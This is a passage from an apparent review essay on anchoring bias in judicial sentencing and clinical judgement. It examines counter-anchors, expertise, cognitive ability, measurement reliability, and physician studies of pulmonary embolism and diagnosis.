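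An experiment with a heckler suggests that this comparison step matters. Trainee lawyers read about a trial in which a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!", and then gave a sentence. According to Imhoff and Nickolaus, the heckler's effect disappeared when participants didn't have to evaluate his suggestion first. The meta-analysis lists two results from this experiment, a d of 0.92 with 90 people and a d of 0.16 with 84. It doesn't label them by condition, but the smaller one presumably comes from the version without the comparison. That result is close to the roadhouse result, and its interval includes zero.

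People may also want their sentence to agree with the answer they have just given. A participant who has ticked "just right" beside nine months will find it awkward to give a sentence of four months.

Across all the legal studies, the comparison step made less difference than the heckler experiment would suggest. Bystranowski and colleagues found a d of 1.06 with the step and 0.78 without it in studies comparing high with low anchors, and practically no difference in studies comparing an anchor with none (0.59 and 0.58). These are comparisons between different studies, and in many of them the anchor was a claim for damages, which a juror has to think about anyway. A heckler's shout or a street number is easy to ignore unless somebody asks about it. The comparison step may therefore matter most for meaningless numbers, which would also explain why the most striking results come from experiments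 that included it.

Clinicians can face the same step in practice. Some software shows a risk estimate and requires the doctor to accept or reject it before continuing, which is effectively a comparison question.

### Cases on paper

All of these judges decided invented cases with nothing at stake. Imhoff and Nickolaus think people process hypothetical cases less thoroughly, which would give an anchor more influence. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, Engel (2022) points out that real courts also constrain judges, who have to give reasons when they depart from established doctrine and, in common-law countries, are bound by precedent. Experiments usually remove most of these constraints to isolate one influence.

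Richer case material does not consistently weaken the effect. In the studies with a no-anchor group, Bystranowski and colleagues found a d of 0.55 for case descriptions under 1,000 words and 0.43 for longer ones, as one would expect if detail reduces the anchor's influence. But studies that played recordings of a mock trial, the format closest to a real trial, had the largest average effect (1.10, from ten effects). In the studies without a no-anchor group, all three formats gave nearly the same result. The evidence therefore doesn't support dismissing the experimental findings as a product of short or sparse case descriptions.

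Anchors may also weaken the link between the facts of a case and the sentence. In *Soziale Informationsverarbeitung in der juristischen Urteilsfindung*, a German dissertation on anchoring in legal judgement, participants who thought a case more serious recommended longer sentences, but this correlation was significantly weaker when they had seen an anchor. If the same happened in court, anchoring would make sentences less responsive to what the defendant did, as well as shifting them up or down.

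### Two demands instead of one

In court, judges usually hear two numbers, one from each side. If the defence's figure cancelled the effect of the prosecutor's, anchoring would matter less there than in the experiments, and a second number might be an easy remedy in other settings too.

Englich doubts that the defence can do this. In an experiment with the rape case, defence lawyers read a prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months and then made their own recommendation. Those who read the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None of them reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. The researchers then gave a second group, of judges and prosecutors, each demand paired with the defence recommendation it had produced. This group's sentences followed the prosecutor's demand, which seemed to influence them mostly through the defence lawyer's recommendation. Each part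 had 42 participants, according to the meta-analysis.

The defence lawyers may have been acting sensibly, since asking for an acquittal when the prosecutor demands 34 months could look unserious. A lawyer may adjust for that without thinking of it as a strategy.

Englich proposed letting the defence speak first as a remedy. In a follow-up with the shoplifting case, the defence always asked for one month and the prosecutor for three or nine. The prosecutor's figure had its usual effect when it came first but no effect when the defence had already spoken. In another follow-up, participants could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones, but their sentences did not differ between the two.

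Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the order of the demands in a much larger, preregistered study of 475 German law students. The students read a detailed file on a manslaughter case in which a man found his partner kissing another man in a bar and killed the other man by hitting him over the head with a bottle. The file included speeches from both sides, and the researchers did not ask the students to make any comparison before choosing a sentence. The table gives the average sentences in months.

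| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands affected the sentence, whichever came first. Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added 13 to 15 months to the sentence, and lowering the defence's by 48 months took off 17 to 18 months. The defence's demand affected the sentence at least as much as the prosecution's, even when it came second.

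The students' sentences varied more when the two demands were further apart, which suggests that individual students did not average them. The standard deviation was between 14 and 21 months when the demands were 30 months apart, and between 28 and 31 when they were 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students started from the high number and others from the low one, so the two influences balanced only in the group's average. The students may also have treated the demands as limits, which left more room to disagree when the limits were far apart. On either account, adding a second anchor moved the average without making individual sentences more consistent, a limited improvement for a defendant, who gets one judge.

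The students could turn back to the first demand while deciding, which may have hidden an effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that judges also have both figures in their notes. Engel cites other experiments in which the assessment people heard last had the strongest effect, the opposite of what Englich found. Of the three results, the best on sample size and planning comes from students rather than judges.

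The meta-analysis results on counter-anchors are also unclear. In studies with a no-anchor group, the main anchor's effect was d = 0.63 alone and 0.40 with a counter-anchor, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In studies comparing high with low anchors, the effect was larger with a counter-anchor (d = 1.18) than without one (0.84). Few studies used counter-anchors. The Volokh Conspiracy post is pessimistic about them because people will settle on one of the available numbers, roughly as the law students seem to have done. It is more hopeful about sentencing guidelines and giving judges reasonable numbers to start from.

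### Why court records cannot settle the question

Studies of real cases, which avoid the problem of invented ones, consistently find that judges' decisions are close to what others recommend. Englich cites two analyses of court files in which judges gave heavy weight to the prosecution's request, and a bail study in which decisions depended on whether the prosecution opposed bail. At an adult felony court in California, sentences followed the probation officer's recommendation. Another German analysis found that both the prosecution's and the defence's requests influenced the sentence.

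Judges' sentences would rise with prosecutors' demands even if anchoring did not exist, because prosecutors ask for more when the crime is worse. Suppose one robber threatens a shopkeeper and another stabs one, and the prosecutor demands two years for the first and six for the second. A judge who never heard either demand would still punish the second robber more. Researchers can adjust for the type of crime and the criminal record, but case files don't record everything the prosecutor and the judge both saw in court.

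Even if a prosecutor's demand is shown to influence a judge's sentence, the influence need not be a bias. The prosecutor knows the case and has seen many like it, so the demand is an informative anchor. A judge who is unsure between two and four years, and moves towards three and a half after hearing the demand, may be making good use of a colleague's opinion. Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge this possibility in their own experiment, where the students could reasonably have treated both demands as advice from fellow lawyers. To show an error, a researcher would have to know how much weight the demand deserved, and nobody has a correct sentence to check it against.

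Randomly changing the sentencing demands in real trials would separate the influence of the number from that of the crime, but it would mean experimenting with people's liberty. Engel notes that deliberately treating similar cases differently may be ethically and politically impossible, so researchers use hypothetical cases.

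## Does expertise or intelligence protect against anchors?

In the German sentencing experiments, random numbers influenced the sentences chosen even by trained lawyers. Testing whether their training reduced the effect requires comparing them with people who have no legal training.

Bystranowski and colleagues compared legal professionals with lay people across the legal experiments they had collected. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was d = 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people (p = 0.30). In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for lay people (p = 0.54). Anchors affected the professionals slightly less in both comparisons, and an earlier meta-analysis of negotiation experiments also found a slightly smaller effect for experts, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

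If the differences are real, legal training removes between about a tenth and a quarter of the effect. That estimate could be too high or too low. The team counted 244 law students as professionals because too few studies used law students to analyse them separately, and this may hide some of the benefit of real experience. Professionals and lay people also tended to appear in different studies, with different cases and anchors, so the gap may have nothing to do with training.

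### The same case for lawyers and students

Giving both groups the same case is a better test. Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, gave 163 people the shoplifting case from the dice experiment. About half were junior lawyers, recent graduates who had begun to gain experience as judges. The rest were students of subjects other than law. As before, the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months, and participants had to judge that demand before giving a sentence. The defence always asked for one month.

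Before choosing a sentence, participants also spent about ten minutes describing a happy or sad event from their own lives. Sad people tend to think more thoroughly than happy people. If anchoring comes from a selective search for facts that fit the anchor, more thorough thinking should make it worse. Englich and Soder expected experts to work much the same way regardless of mood.

| Participants | Mood | Sentence after a demand of 3 months | Sentence after a demand of 9 months | Anchoring index |
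|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | Sad | 4.9 months | 7.4 months | 0.43 |
| Junior lawyers | Happy | 5.4 months | 8.6 months | 0.53 |
| Students | Sad | 3.1 months | 6.2 months | 0.52 |
| Students | Happy | 5.0 months | 5.3 months | 0.04 |

The lawyers followed the prosecutor's demand in both moods, about as closely as the sad students did. Only the happy students ignored it. The claim about mood needs a larger replication because it rests on a comparison between all eight groups that only just reached significance, both here and in a second experiment on different questions. The evidence that expertise didn't protect the lawyers is clearer, although they were so new to the job that they were experts only by comparison with the students.

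The lawyers were also more certain of their sentences, rating their certainty at 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.8 for the students. Englich and Soder write that across this research, including the studies with experienced judges, greater certainty is the only consistent difference between experts and lay people. If doctors are similar, this is worrying, because a doctor who feels sure of an estimate has little reason to ask a colleague to check it.

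In Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment, a listing price in a booklet influenced estate agents' valuations of a house about as much as it influenced undergraduates' valuations. The agents may have been right to give the price some weight, but one would expect people who value houses for a living to rely on it less than students do.

### Years in a profession and knowledge of the number

Long experience in a field is different from knowing the quantity being estimated. A judge with 15 years' experience knows a great deal about law and thieves, but nobody can know the correct sentence length for a theft. Knowing the exact quantity should remove the anchoring effect, but doctors usually have only partial knowledge of a patient's risk.

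Several studies suggest that partial knowledge helps. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment with the bag of numbered slips, the students who considered themselves knowledgeable showed no anchoring effect. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013) found smaller effects among people with more knowledge in all four studies in *Knowledge matters*. Americans tended to anchor less on questions about the United States than on questions about India, and Indians showed the reverse pattern. Because the same people answered both sets of questions, general intelligence can't explain the difference. In the last study, giving participants relevant information reduced the anchoring effect.

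One study found that before Germany adopted the euro, Germans anchored more when they judged prices in euros than in marks. Some months after the change, they anchored more in marks. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, cite this study as evidence that knowledge protects against anchoring, but they also cite one in which people who knew more about German cars were no less susceptible when they estimated car prices.

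Their own experiments tested whether anchors affect people's estimates of what they have just done, which they ought to know well. Students climbed a flight of 23 stairs, and an experimenter then asked them whether they had climbed more or fewer than 11 steps, or more or fewer than 35. The average estimates were 19.9 after the low anchor and 28.0 after the high one, compared with 23.2 among students given no anchor. In another experiment, 194 students worked in pairs, with one solving 18 mazes while the other watched. When both estimated the number of mazes, the anchors affected the solvers as much as the watchers.

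Cheek and colleagues conclude that there are limits to what knowledge can do. Their results may have more to do with the kind of knowledge the students had. A student who has climbed the stairs has probably not counted them, and so knows little more about their number than a bystander does. A surgeon who has performed an operation hundreds of times may be in the same position if never told how many of those patients had complications.

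Psychologists who study estimation distinguish knowing how things rank from knowing what values they typically have. A doctor may know that one patient is more likely to have a clot than another, without knowing whether the two risks are 5% and 10% or 30% and 60%. In one experiment, 52 students had two minutes to study either the populations or the capital cities of 12 African countries. They then estimated populations after considering an anchor of 2 million or 150 million, which the instructions described as random. The anchors had much less effect on those who had studied populations, even for countries they had not studied. A second experiment taught the two kinds of knowledge separately, and only knowledge of typical values reduced the effect.

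Englich and Soder's second experiment seems to contradict this. In it, 120 students in Cologne estimated either the height of the Brandenburg Gate, about which they knew little, or the average rent of a student flat, about which they knew a lot. Knowledge of rents did not remove the anchoring effect. Averaged over the two moods, the anchoring index was about 0.33 for the rent and 0.41 for the gate, a small difference.

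But the researchers had chosen the anchors from an earlier group of students' estimates, which varied far less for the rent. The anchors were €200 and €300 for the rent, and 10 and 50 metres for the gate. As a result, they moved the average rent estimate by about 13% of its value and the average height estimate by more than half. Knowledge may reduce the range of numbers people find plausible, so that an anchor has less room to mislead them, rather than make them better at resisting a plausible number. That would also explain why estimates of the African populations were easier to protect, since both anchors were extreme and a student who had seen the list could tell. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

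### Cognitive ability

Intelligence could protect people by helping them to work out a better estimate, or by making them more inclined to question the number in front of them. Researchers have looked at both possibilities, often using the cognitive reflection test for the second. This is a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. One of them asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. (The tempting answer is 100 minutes, and the right one is 5.)

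Most early results showed no protective effect. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) reviews three of them, including the following two. Stanovich and West (2008) found no link between anchoring and scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2009) found that people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test were less prone to several other biases, but not to anchoring.

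The third result gives more support to the idea that intelligence protects against anchors. In *Anchoring and cognitive ability*, Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) asked people how much they would pay for consumer goods after they had considered an uninformative number. The anchoring effect was smaller in people with higher cognitive ability, though it did not disappear. According to Beblo and colleagues, the effect was smaller in people who scored higher on a full test of cognitive ability, but it did not vary with scores on the cognitive reflection test. The choice of test may therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies.

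In a 2014 study by Welsh, Delfabbro and colleagues, people with varied levels of education made estimates in the presence of anchors while playing a simulated card game similar to poker. Education made no difference to how much they anchored. People with better numerical reasoning and higher reflection scores anchored less because they were more likely to improve as the game went on. Ability seems to have helped them learn the task, and what they learned then protected them from anchors, which fits the evidence on knowledge.

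Welsh (2021), in *Does anything predict anchoring bias?*, tested a much broader set of possible predictors. The 301 participants, most of them students or graduates, estimated the number of small circles in ten pictures. Each true number, from 150 to 350, appeared twice, once with an anchor of half the true number and once with an anchor of one and a half times it. The average anchoring index was 0.18. Participants also took tests of eight broad mental abilities and completed measures of personality, attention and decision style.

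Only two of the eight abilities correlated significantly with anchoring: quantitative ability (−0.16) and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (−0.12). A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the differences in anchoring between people. Anchoring had no significant relation to education level, attention, decision style or any of the five main personality traits. Welsh adds that the task came near the end of a two-hour session, and that people relied more on the anchors in the last five pictures than in the first five. Fatigue may have hidden a stronger relation with ability.

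*Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) reports the strongest correlation, but it has the weakest support. In the study, 236 students in Serbia answered 24 general-knowledge questions, then answered them again after considering an anchor that a computer had set 20% to 80% above or below their first answer. On average, they moved towards the anchor by 21% of their first answer. Intelligence had no overall relation to how far they moved.

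Teovanović had predicted that intelligence would help only people who stop to think. Of the 236 students, 199 got every question on the reflection test wrong, and among them intelligence again made no difference. Among the 37 who got at least one right, the more intelligent students anchored much less (a correlation of −0.51). But with only 37 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.22 to −0.72. Teovanović thinks the weaker end of that range is more likely given earlier findings, and recommends replication with a larger sample and a better test of reflection.

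### Can anyone measure how susceptible a person is?

All the studies of ability give each person, or each group of people, a score for how strongly anchors affect them. A correlation between ability and that score means little unless the score is reliable, meaning that a person who anchors heavily on one question also tends to do so on the next. Random errors in individual scores tend to average out over many people, so an experiment can establish a large average anchoring effect without identifying the people most prone to it.

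*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) draws on a collection of more than 50,000 estimates. It analyses 41 usable studies, with 9,825 participants in all, in which people answered more than one anchoring question. Susceptibility scores were calculated in up to four ways for each study. The correlation between a person's scores on two questions averaged only 0.126, and fewer than a quarter of the 146 correlations reached 0.3, the minimum researchers generally want.

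A longer test is more reliable, because random errors tend to cancel out. If the average correlation between questions is r, the reliability of a test with k questions is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of r = 0.126 between questions, a two-question test has a reliability of about 0.22, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect. These studies typically use six questions, which gives a reliability of 0.46. Reaching the usual minimum of 0.7 would take about 17 questions.

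Low reliability makes correlations look weaker than they are, by an amount that researchers can calculate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose intelligence protects people from anchoring, with a true correlation of −0.5. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and the anchoring score has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation would be −0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.2), or about −0.21. A strong relation would look weak, and a small study could easily miss it. The table shows the observed correlation for longer anchoring tests and for a weaker true relation.

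| Anchoring questions | Reliability of the score | Observed if the true correlation is −0.5 | Observed if the true correlation is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0.46 | −0.32 | −0.13 |
| 17 | 0.71 | −0.40 | −0.16 |

The early studies that found no link between intelligence and anchoring are therefore weak evidence that there is none. The correlation of −0.16 in the circle experiment may also understate the link. If the anchoring score there had a reliability of 0.2, the true correlation would be about −0.38. The 0.2 is a guess, since Welsh does not report the reliability.

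Low reliability may mean that susceptibility to anchors is poorly measured, but it may also mean that there is little to measure. Röseler and colleagues suggest that anchors may affect everyone about equally, that a person's susceptibility may change quickly, or that no such trait exists. In any of these cases, better tests would not reveal a group of resistant people. The data aren't yet enough to distinguish these possibilities from poor measurement.

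Some studies did produce consistent scores, but most of those scores seem to have measured something other than susceptibility to anchoring. If an experiment uses only high anchors, people who tend to give large numbers end up closer to the anchors and look more susceptible, whether or not the anchors affected them. Röseler's team found that studies with consistent scores usually had this problem.

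Beblo's team ran their own experiment, which shows how measuring anchoring by distance from the anchor can mislead. They asked 188 people in Mannheim what they would charge for ten minutes of simple office work. The instructions explained the payment rule using example prices that averaged either €0.53 or €5.33. Graduates' demands were €7.46 away from the average example price, compared with €2.67 for other people. Beblo's team conclude that education protects against anchoring. But the examples don't influence someone who always charges €12 or someone who always charges €3, yet the first will be far from both averages and the second within €2.50 of both. Graduates' demands may be further away simply because they expect higher pay.

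Teovanović's scores were more consistent, with a reliability of 0.71, as one would expect from 24 questions with an average correlation of 0.11. Röseler and colleagues do not accept the scores as measures of anchoring, because the students had already written down their own estimates, which may have acted as a second anchor. The score would then measure whether a person prefers an outside number to their own, which is close to what researchers on advice call the weight of advice. That preference seems fairly stable from one question to the next.

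### Choosing and training clinicians

Hospitals could use ability tests to try to select people who resist anchors. In the circle experiment, the correlation between anchoring and quantitative ability was −0.16, and individual anchoring scores had a standard deviation of about 0.17. As a rough estimate from these figures, a hospital that hired only the top tenth of such a group by quantitative ability would lower its average anchoring index from 0.18 to about 0.13. Noise in the anchoring scores does not affect this estimate, because random errors cancel out in a group average. Medical schools already select for academic ability, so applicants for hospital jobs differ less in ability and the real benefit would probably be smaller. Welsh also concludes that the correlations are of little use for selecting staff.

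Testing applicants for susceptibility to anchoring would work no better. With a reliability of 0.2, an applicant who scored ten points above average would, on average, score only two points above average on a second version of the test, because most of the original lead would be luck. Röseler and colleagues also found no open data sets with estimates by experts, so nobody knows whether some doctors are consistently more resistant than others.

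The legal evidence is consistent with a modest benefit from professional experience, but not with one large enough to justify exempting senior doctors from the safeguards a hospital adopts for junior ones. Experienced pathologists may still use AI advice differently from novices, but that depends on how well they can judge an informative anchor.

Training is more likely to work if it teaches numbers. The most encouraging experiments gave people facts about the quantity they were about to estimate, such as the typical size of a country's population. Doctors could similarly be taught how often patients with a given set of symptoms turn out to have a clot, and be told the outcomes of the patients whose risk they have estimated. The participants in the population experiments were students who made their estimates minutes after learning the facts. It is not known whether the protection would last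 for months or hold up during a busy shift.

A figure learned in training would itself be an anchor, though an informative one, so it would have to be right for the patients the doctor sees. A doctor who learned the rate of clots in a specialist chest clinic and then moved to general practice, where far fewer patients with chest pain have clots, would probably overestimate the risk.

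## Do irrelevant numbers change what doctors estimate and do?

Brewer and colleagues mailed a written case to 461 family doctors in Iowa and received 191 replies. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with a cough, a mild fever, shortness of breath and chest pain. Her fast heartbeat suggested a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, but her legs weren't swollen and she had not had surgery recently. The researchers mixed the clues on purpose to keep the doctors uncertain. Each doctor first said whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than a given figure, which was 1% for one group and 90% for the other, and then estimated the chance.

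The estimates averaged 23% after the question about 1% and 53% after the question about 90%. The anchoring index is 30 / 89, or about 0.34, almost the same as for the wheel of fortune. The correlation between anchor and estimate was 0.51, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 1.2, so the effect was larger than the average across anchoring experiments.

The Iowa doctors were not told that the numbers were random, and some may have taken 90% as a hint. The survey also had no group without an anchor, so we can't tell whether the high anchor raised estimates, the low anchor lowered them, or both. Doctors' estimates can be far too high even without an anchor. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, the median estimate of one patient's chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, but the evidence supported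 0.2%. If the Iowa doctors also tended to overestimate, the question about 1% may have made their estimates more accurate.

### From the estimate to the treatment

The Iowa doctors also ticked what they would do next: wait and see, order a lung scan, order an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels), admit the patient to hospital, or give a blood thinner. The researchers scored each doctor by the most aggressive option ticked, with 1 for waiting, 2 for testing and 3 for treating or admitting. The anchors moved the estimates by 30 points but did not change these scores.

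It is possible to work out roughly how big a difference to expect. Doctors with higher estimates did choose more aggressive care, with a correlation of 0.33. If the anchor had changed the estimates and the estimates had then determined the treatment, the correlation between anchor and treatment should have been the product of the two:

0.51 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17

That amounts to about one doctor in five moving up a category. The observed correlation was −0.01. With 174 doctors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.14, and the expected value is just outside it. This is evidence against the idea that treatment simply followed the estimates, but an effect half that size would fit the data.

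A parallel experiment with HIV-positive patients is less informative about choices, because the analysis included only 81 people, recruited in the dining room of an AIDS organisation in New York. The patients imagined that a condom had broken during sex with an HIV-negative partner, and estimated the partner's chance of infection after comparing it with 1% or 90%. They then ticked what they would recommend the partner do, from nothing to taking preventive drugs.

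| | Family doctors | HIV-positive patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after 1% | 23% | 43% |
| Average estimate after 90% | 53% | 64% |
| Anchoring index | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of anchor with estimate | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Correlation of estimate with choice | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Expected correlation of anchor with choice | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Observed correlation of anchor with choice | −0.01 | −0.10 |

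A sample of 81 is too small to distinguish an expected correlation of 0.10 from zero, so the argument about choices depends mostly on the data from the doctors.

Their treatment scores were a coarse measure. Of the 174 doctors, 112 fell into the middle category, ordering a test. Ordering a test is sensible whether the chance of an embolism is 23% or 53%, so the anchor could change the decision only of a doctor who was close to waiting or treating. Brewer and colleagues tried other ways of scoring the answers and got much the same result, but every version relied on the same tick boxes.

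The expected correlation of 0.17 may also be too high. It assumes that doctors treated more aggressively because their estimates were higher. The journal's editor suggested that some doctors may worry more, and that worry raises both the estimate and the urge to act. If so, a question on a form could raise the estimate without raising the worry.

This would also explain an odd finding in both experiments. Among doctors who gave the same estimate, those who had seen the low anchor chose slightly more aggressive care. A doctor who still says 40% after a question about 1% is probably more concerned about the patient than one who says 40% after a question about 90%. Brewer and colleagues instead thought that the anchor might be affecting choices in the opposite direction from estimates.

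Evidence from real patients also suggests that doctors' treatment decisions don't always follow their estimates. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, studied doctors at a student health service in Pennsylvania who had been overestimating the probability that a sore throat was a streptococcal infection. Training reduced the overestimates markedly. If the doctors had based their prescriptions on these estimates, they should then have prescribed fewer antibiotics, but they prescribed them to 34.5% of patients before the training and 40% after it. The analysis was retrospective and compared different patients before and after, but it found no evidence that better estimates led to less treatment.

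Anchors can affect choices in other settings. Brewer and colleagues mention a study in which supermarkets sold more of a product when it was priced at five for a dollar than at 20 cents each. The shoppers were choosing how many to buy, whereas the Iowa doctors were choosing between kinds of action. Anchors might therefore affect the dose of a drug more than the decision to prescribe it, though neither of the Iowa team's experiments tested doses. Brewer and colleagues also consider it plausible that a doctor could pass a distorted estimate on to a patient, who then acts on it, but they did not test this.

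### Telling doctors that someone will check

The Iowa survey also tested whether doctors resist an anchor better when they expect to defend their answers. The researchers told some randomly chosen doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their responses. These doctors had to justify their answers in writing and say when the group could contact them.

Expecting a review did not reduce the effect of the anchor. Doctors who expected one estimated 21% after the low anchor and 54% after the high one, compared with 24% and 53% for the others. Another part of the same survey suggests that they took the warning of a review seriously. *The effects of accountability on bias in physician decision making* (Schwartz, Chapman and colleagues, 2004) reports that offering doctors a second attractive drug made them more likely to prescribe neither and just refer the patient, and that this bias was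 stronger among the doctors who had to defend their decisions.

About half as many doctors replied when the survey threatened a review. Those who did may have been unusually confident or conscientious, although they were similar to the others in age, gender and years in practice. The result fits the evidence that paying people for accuracy does little to reduce anchoring. If people don't notice an anchor's influence, a stronger motive to be right won't help them correct for it.

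### Absurd numbers, random numbers and a colleague's opinion

Participants could have taken the question about 90% as a hint, but *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* (Phang, Ravani and colleagues, 2015) used numbers that no doctor should have believed. Before reading about a young woman who was losing weight, 55 doctors in specialist training in Calgary rated their agreement with one of two statements about such women: that more than 95% have an overactive thyroid, or that fewer than one in 100 million do. In a second case, the absurd statement was about heart failure, an alternative diagnosis to the lung disease whose probability they had to estimate.

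The trainees' odds for the disease were 2.04 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.81). A trainee who would have said 30% after the low anchor would say about 47% after the high one. The interval runs from almost no effect to one about as large as Iowa's, where the two averages differ by an odds ratio of about 3.8.

Most of these trainees had learned to calculate probabilities from a disease's prevalence and the strength of the evidence, which should have made the absurd statements harmless. But they had only 90 seconds per case and could not look anything up. Irrelevant clinical details affected them at least as much as the numbers did. Adding typical but uninformative features to a case, such as obesity in a patient with a suspected rare hormone disorder, multiplied the odds by 2.83. Phang and colleagues did not ask about treatment.

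A number that appears random is a stricter test of anchoring, but the participants in this test were not clinicians. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, Lewinson and Katz (2020) paid online workers to read about a man with chronic leg pain after a car crash. Some of the 385 participants in the analysis then spun a virtual wheel numbered from 0 to 10, which the researchers had rigged to stop at 2 or 8. They said whether the man's pain was higher or lower than that number, and rated it from 0 to 10. The median rating was 6 after a 2 and 8 after an 8, an anchoring index of 0.33. The median was 7 both for people who spun a wheel of letters and for those who spun no wheel.

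Some of these workers may simply have repeated the number. Of those whose wheel stopped at 8, 39% rated the pain at exactly 8, compared with 18% of those who saw letters. Lewinson and Katz found a reliable effect only among people who said the wheel had influenced them, which contradicts Wilson's experiments. But 17% of people who spun the letter wheel also said the letter had influenced their rating, so these reports are a poor guide to whether the wheel had an effect. People who gave a high rating may also have concluded afterwards that the wheel had affected them.

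The people who began without a wheel later spun one that stopped at 8, and rated Steve's pain again. Their median rating stayed at 7. Having already made a judgement may have protected them from the random number, but it can also keep people from responding enough to good evidence. Lewinson and Katz describe an earlier experiment in which 423 people working or training in health care judged the pain of patients with headaches. Those who heard the patient's own rating first tended to agree with it, while those who had already given a rating tended to keep it or change it too little, although the patient's rating was the best evidence they had.

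Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, showed 27 radiologists a random percentage before each mammogram and presented it as another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologists gave their own estimate, looked at the image, and then gave a final estimate.

In the second of two experiments, 15 radiologists rated some mammograms with the number and some without. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy image, was 0.71 without the number and 0.48 with it, which is no better than chance. On the face of it, the number made the radiologists disregard the image.

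The experiment is too small to support that conclusion firmly. Each radiologist saw only 12 mammograms, some for a fifth of a second, and the researchers had to pool everyone's answers to calculate the AUC. In a separate analysis of the images shown without a number, the presence of cancer did not reliably predict the final estimate (p = 0.12), so it isn't clear how well these radiologists were reading the images. Branch and colleagues call the work a pilot and expect the effect to be subtler under most conditions. The radiologists also had reason to trust a colleague's estimate, so it was reasonable for them to give this misleading advice some weight.

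### A diagnosis instead of a number

In the largest study of anchoring in real medical practice, the anchor was a nurse's note rather than a number. In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a nurse records the reason for the visit before the doctor sees the patient. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined the records of 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of the visits. The table gives the results, adjusted for differences between the patients.

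| | Entry mentions heart failure | Entry does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Testing less would have been right if the entry had signalled a lower risk of embolism, but the last row suggests that it did not. The confidence interval for the difference in that row, −0.23 to 0.36 percentage points, includes a risk about a fifth lower when the entry mentioned heart failure, whereas doctors tested a third less often. Emergency doctors diagnosed 2 of the 43 embolisms that came to light within 30 days among patients whose entry mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 among the other patients.

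Nurses have reasons for writing "heart failure", however. The patients whose entries mentioned it had been in hospital for heart failure more often in the previous year, and fewer of them had a fast heartbeat or low oxygen. Ly and colleagues adjusted for this and compared visits to the same doctor, but the records leave out things the doctor could see, such as swelling in both legs. A patient who tells the nurse that it's the heart failure again will probably tell the doctor too, and then the patient's words may have influenced the doctor more than the nurse's entry did. Ly and colleagues also do not know whether the delayed diagnoses harmed anyone.

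In an interview, *Cognitive Biases Can Influence Doctors' Decisions* (2023), Ly explained the result by describing Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. The comparison is misleading because the nurse's entry was true and relevant, it contained no number, and the doctors did not have to estimate anything. The study is evidence of diagnostic anchoring, and *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023), on the US government's patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, presents it that way.

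The Iowa and Veterans Affairs studies both concern pulmonary embolism, but their results are almost opposite. In Iowa, a number changed the doctors' estimates but not their decisions about tests and treatment. In the emergency departments, the words "heart failure" were associated with a large difference in testing. This may be partly because the Iowa question mentioned pulmonary embolism to every doctor, whichever number came with it, and only 14 of the 174 chose to wait and see. Emergency doctors who read "heart failure" got no such reminder. Whether doctors order a test may depend more on whether they think of the disease than on the probability they give it. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess, but if it is right, software that names an overlooked diagnosis could change care more than software that refines a probability.

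### What written cases can show

Ly and colleagues could not assign the nurses' entries at random. The great advantage of a vignette is that researchers can randomly give one group of doctors a different number or label, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from that change or from chance.

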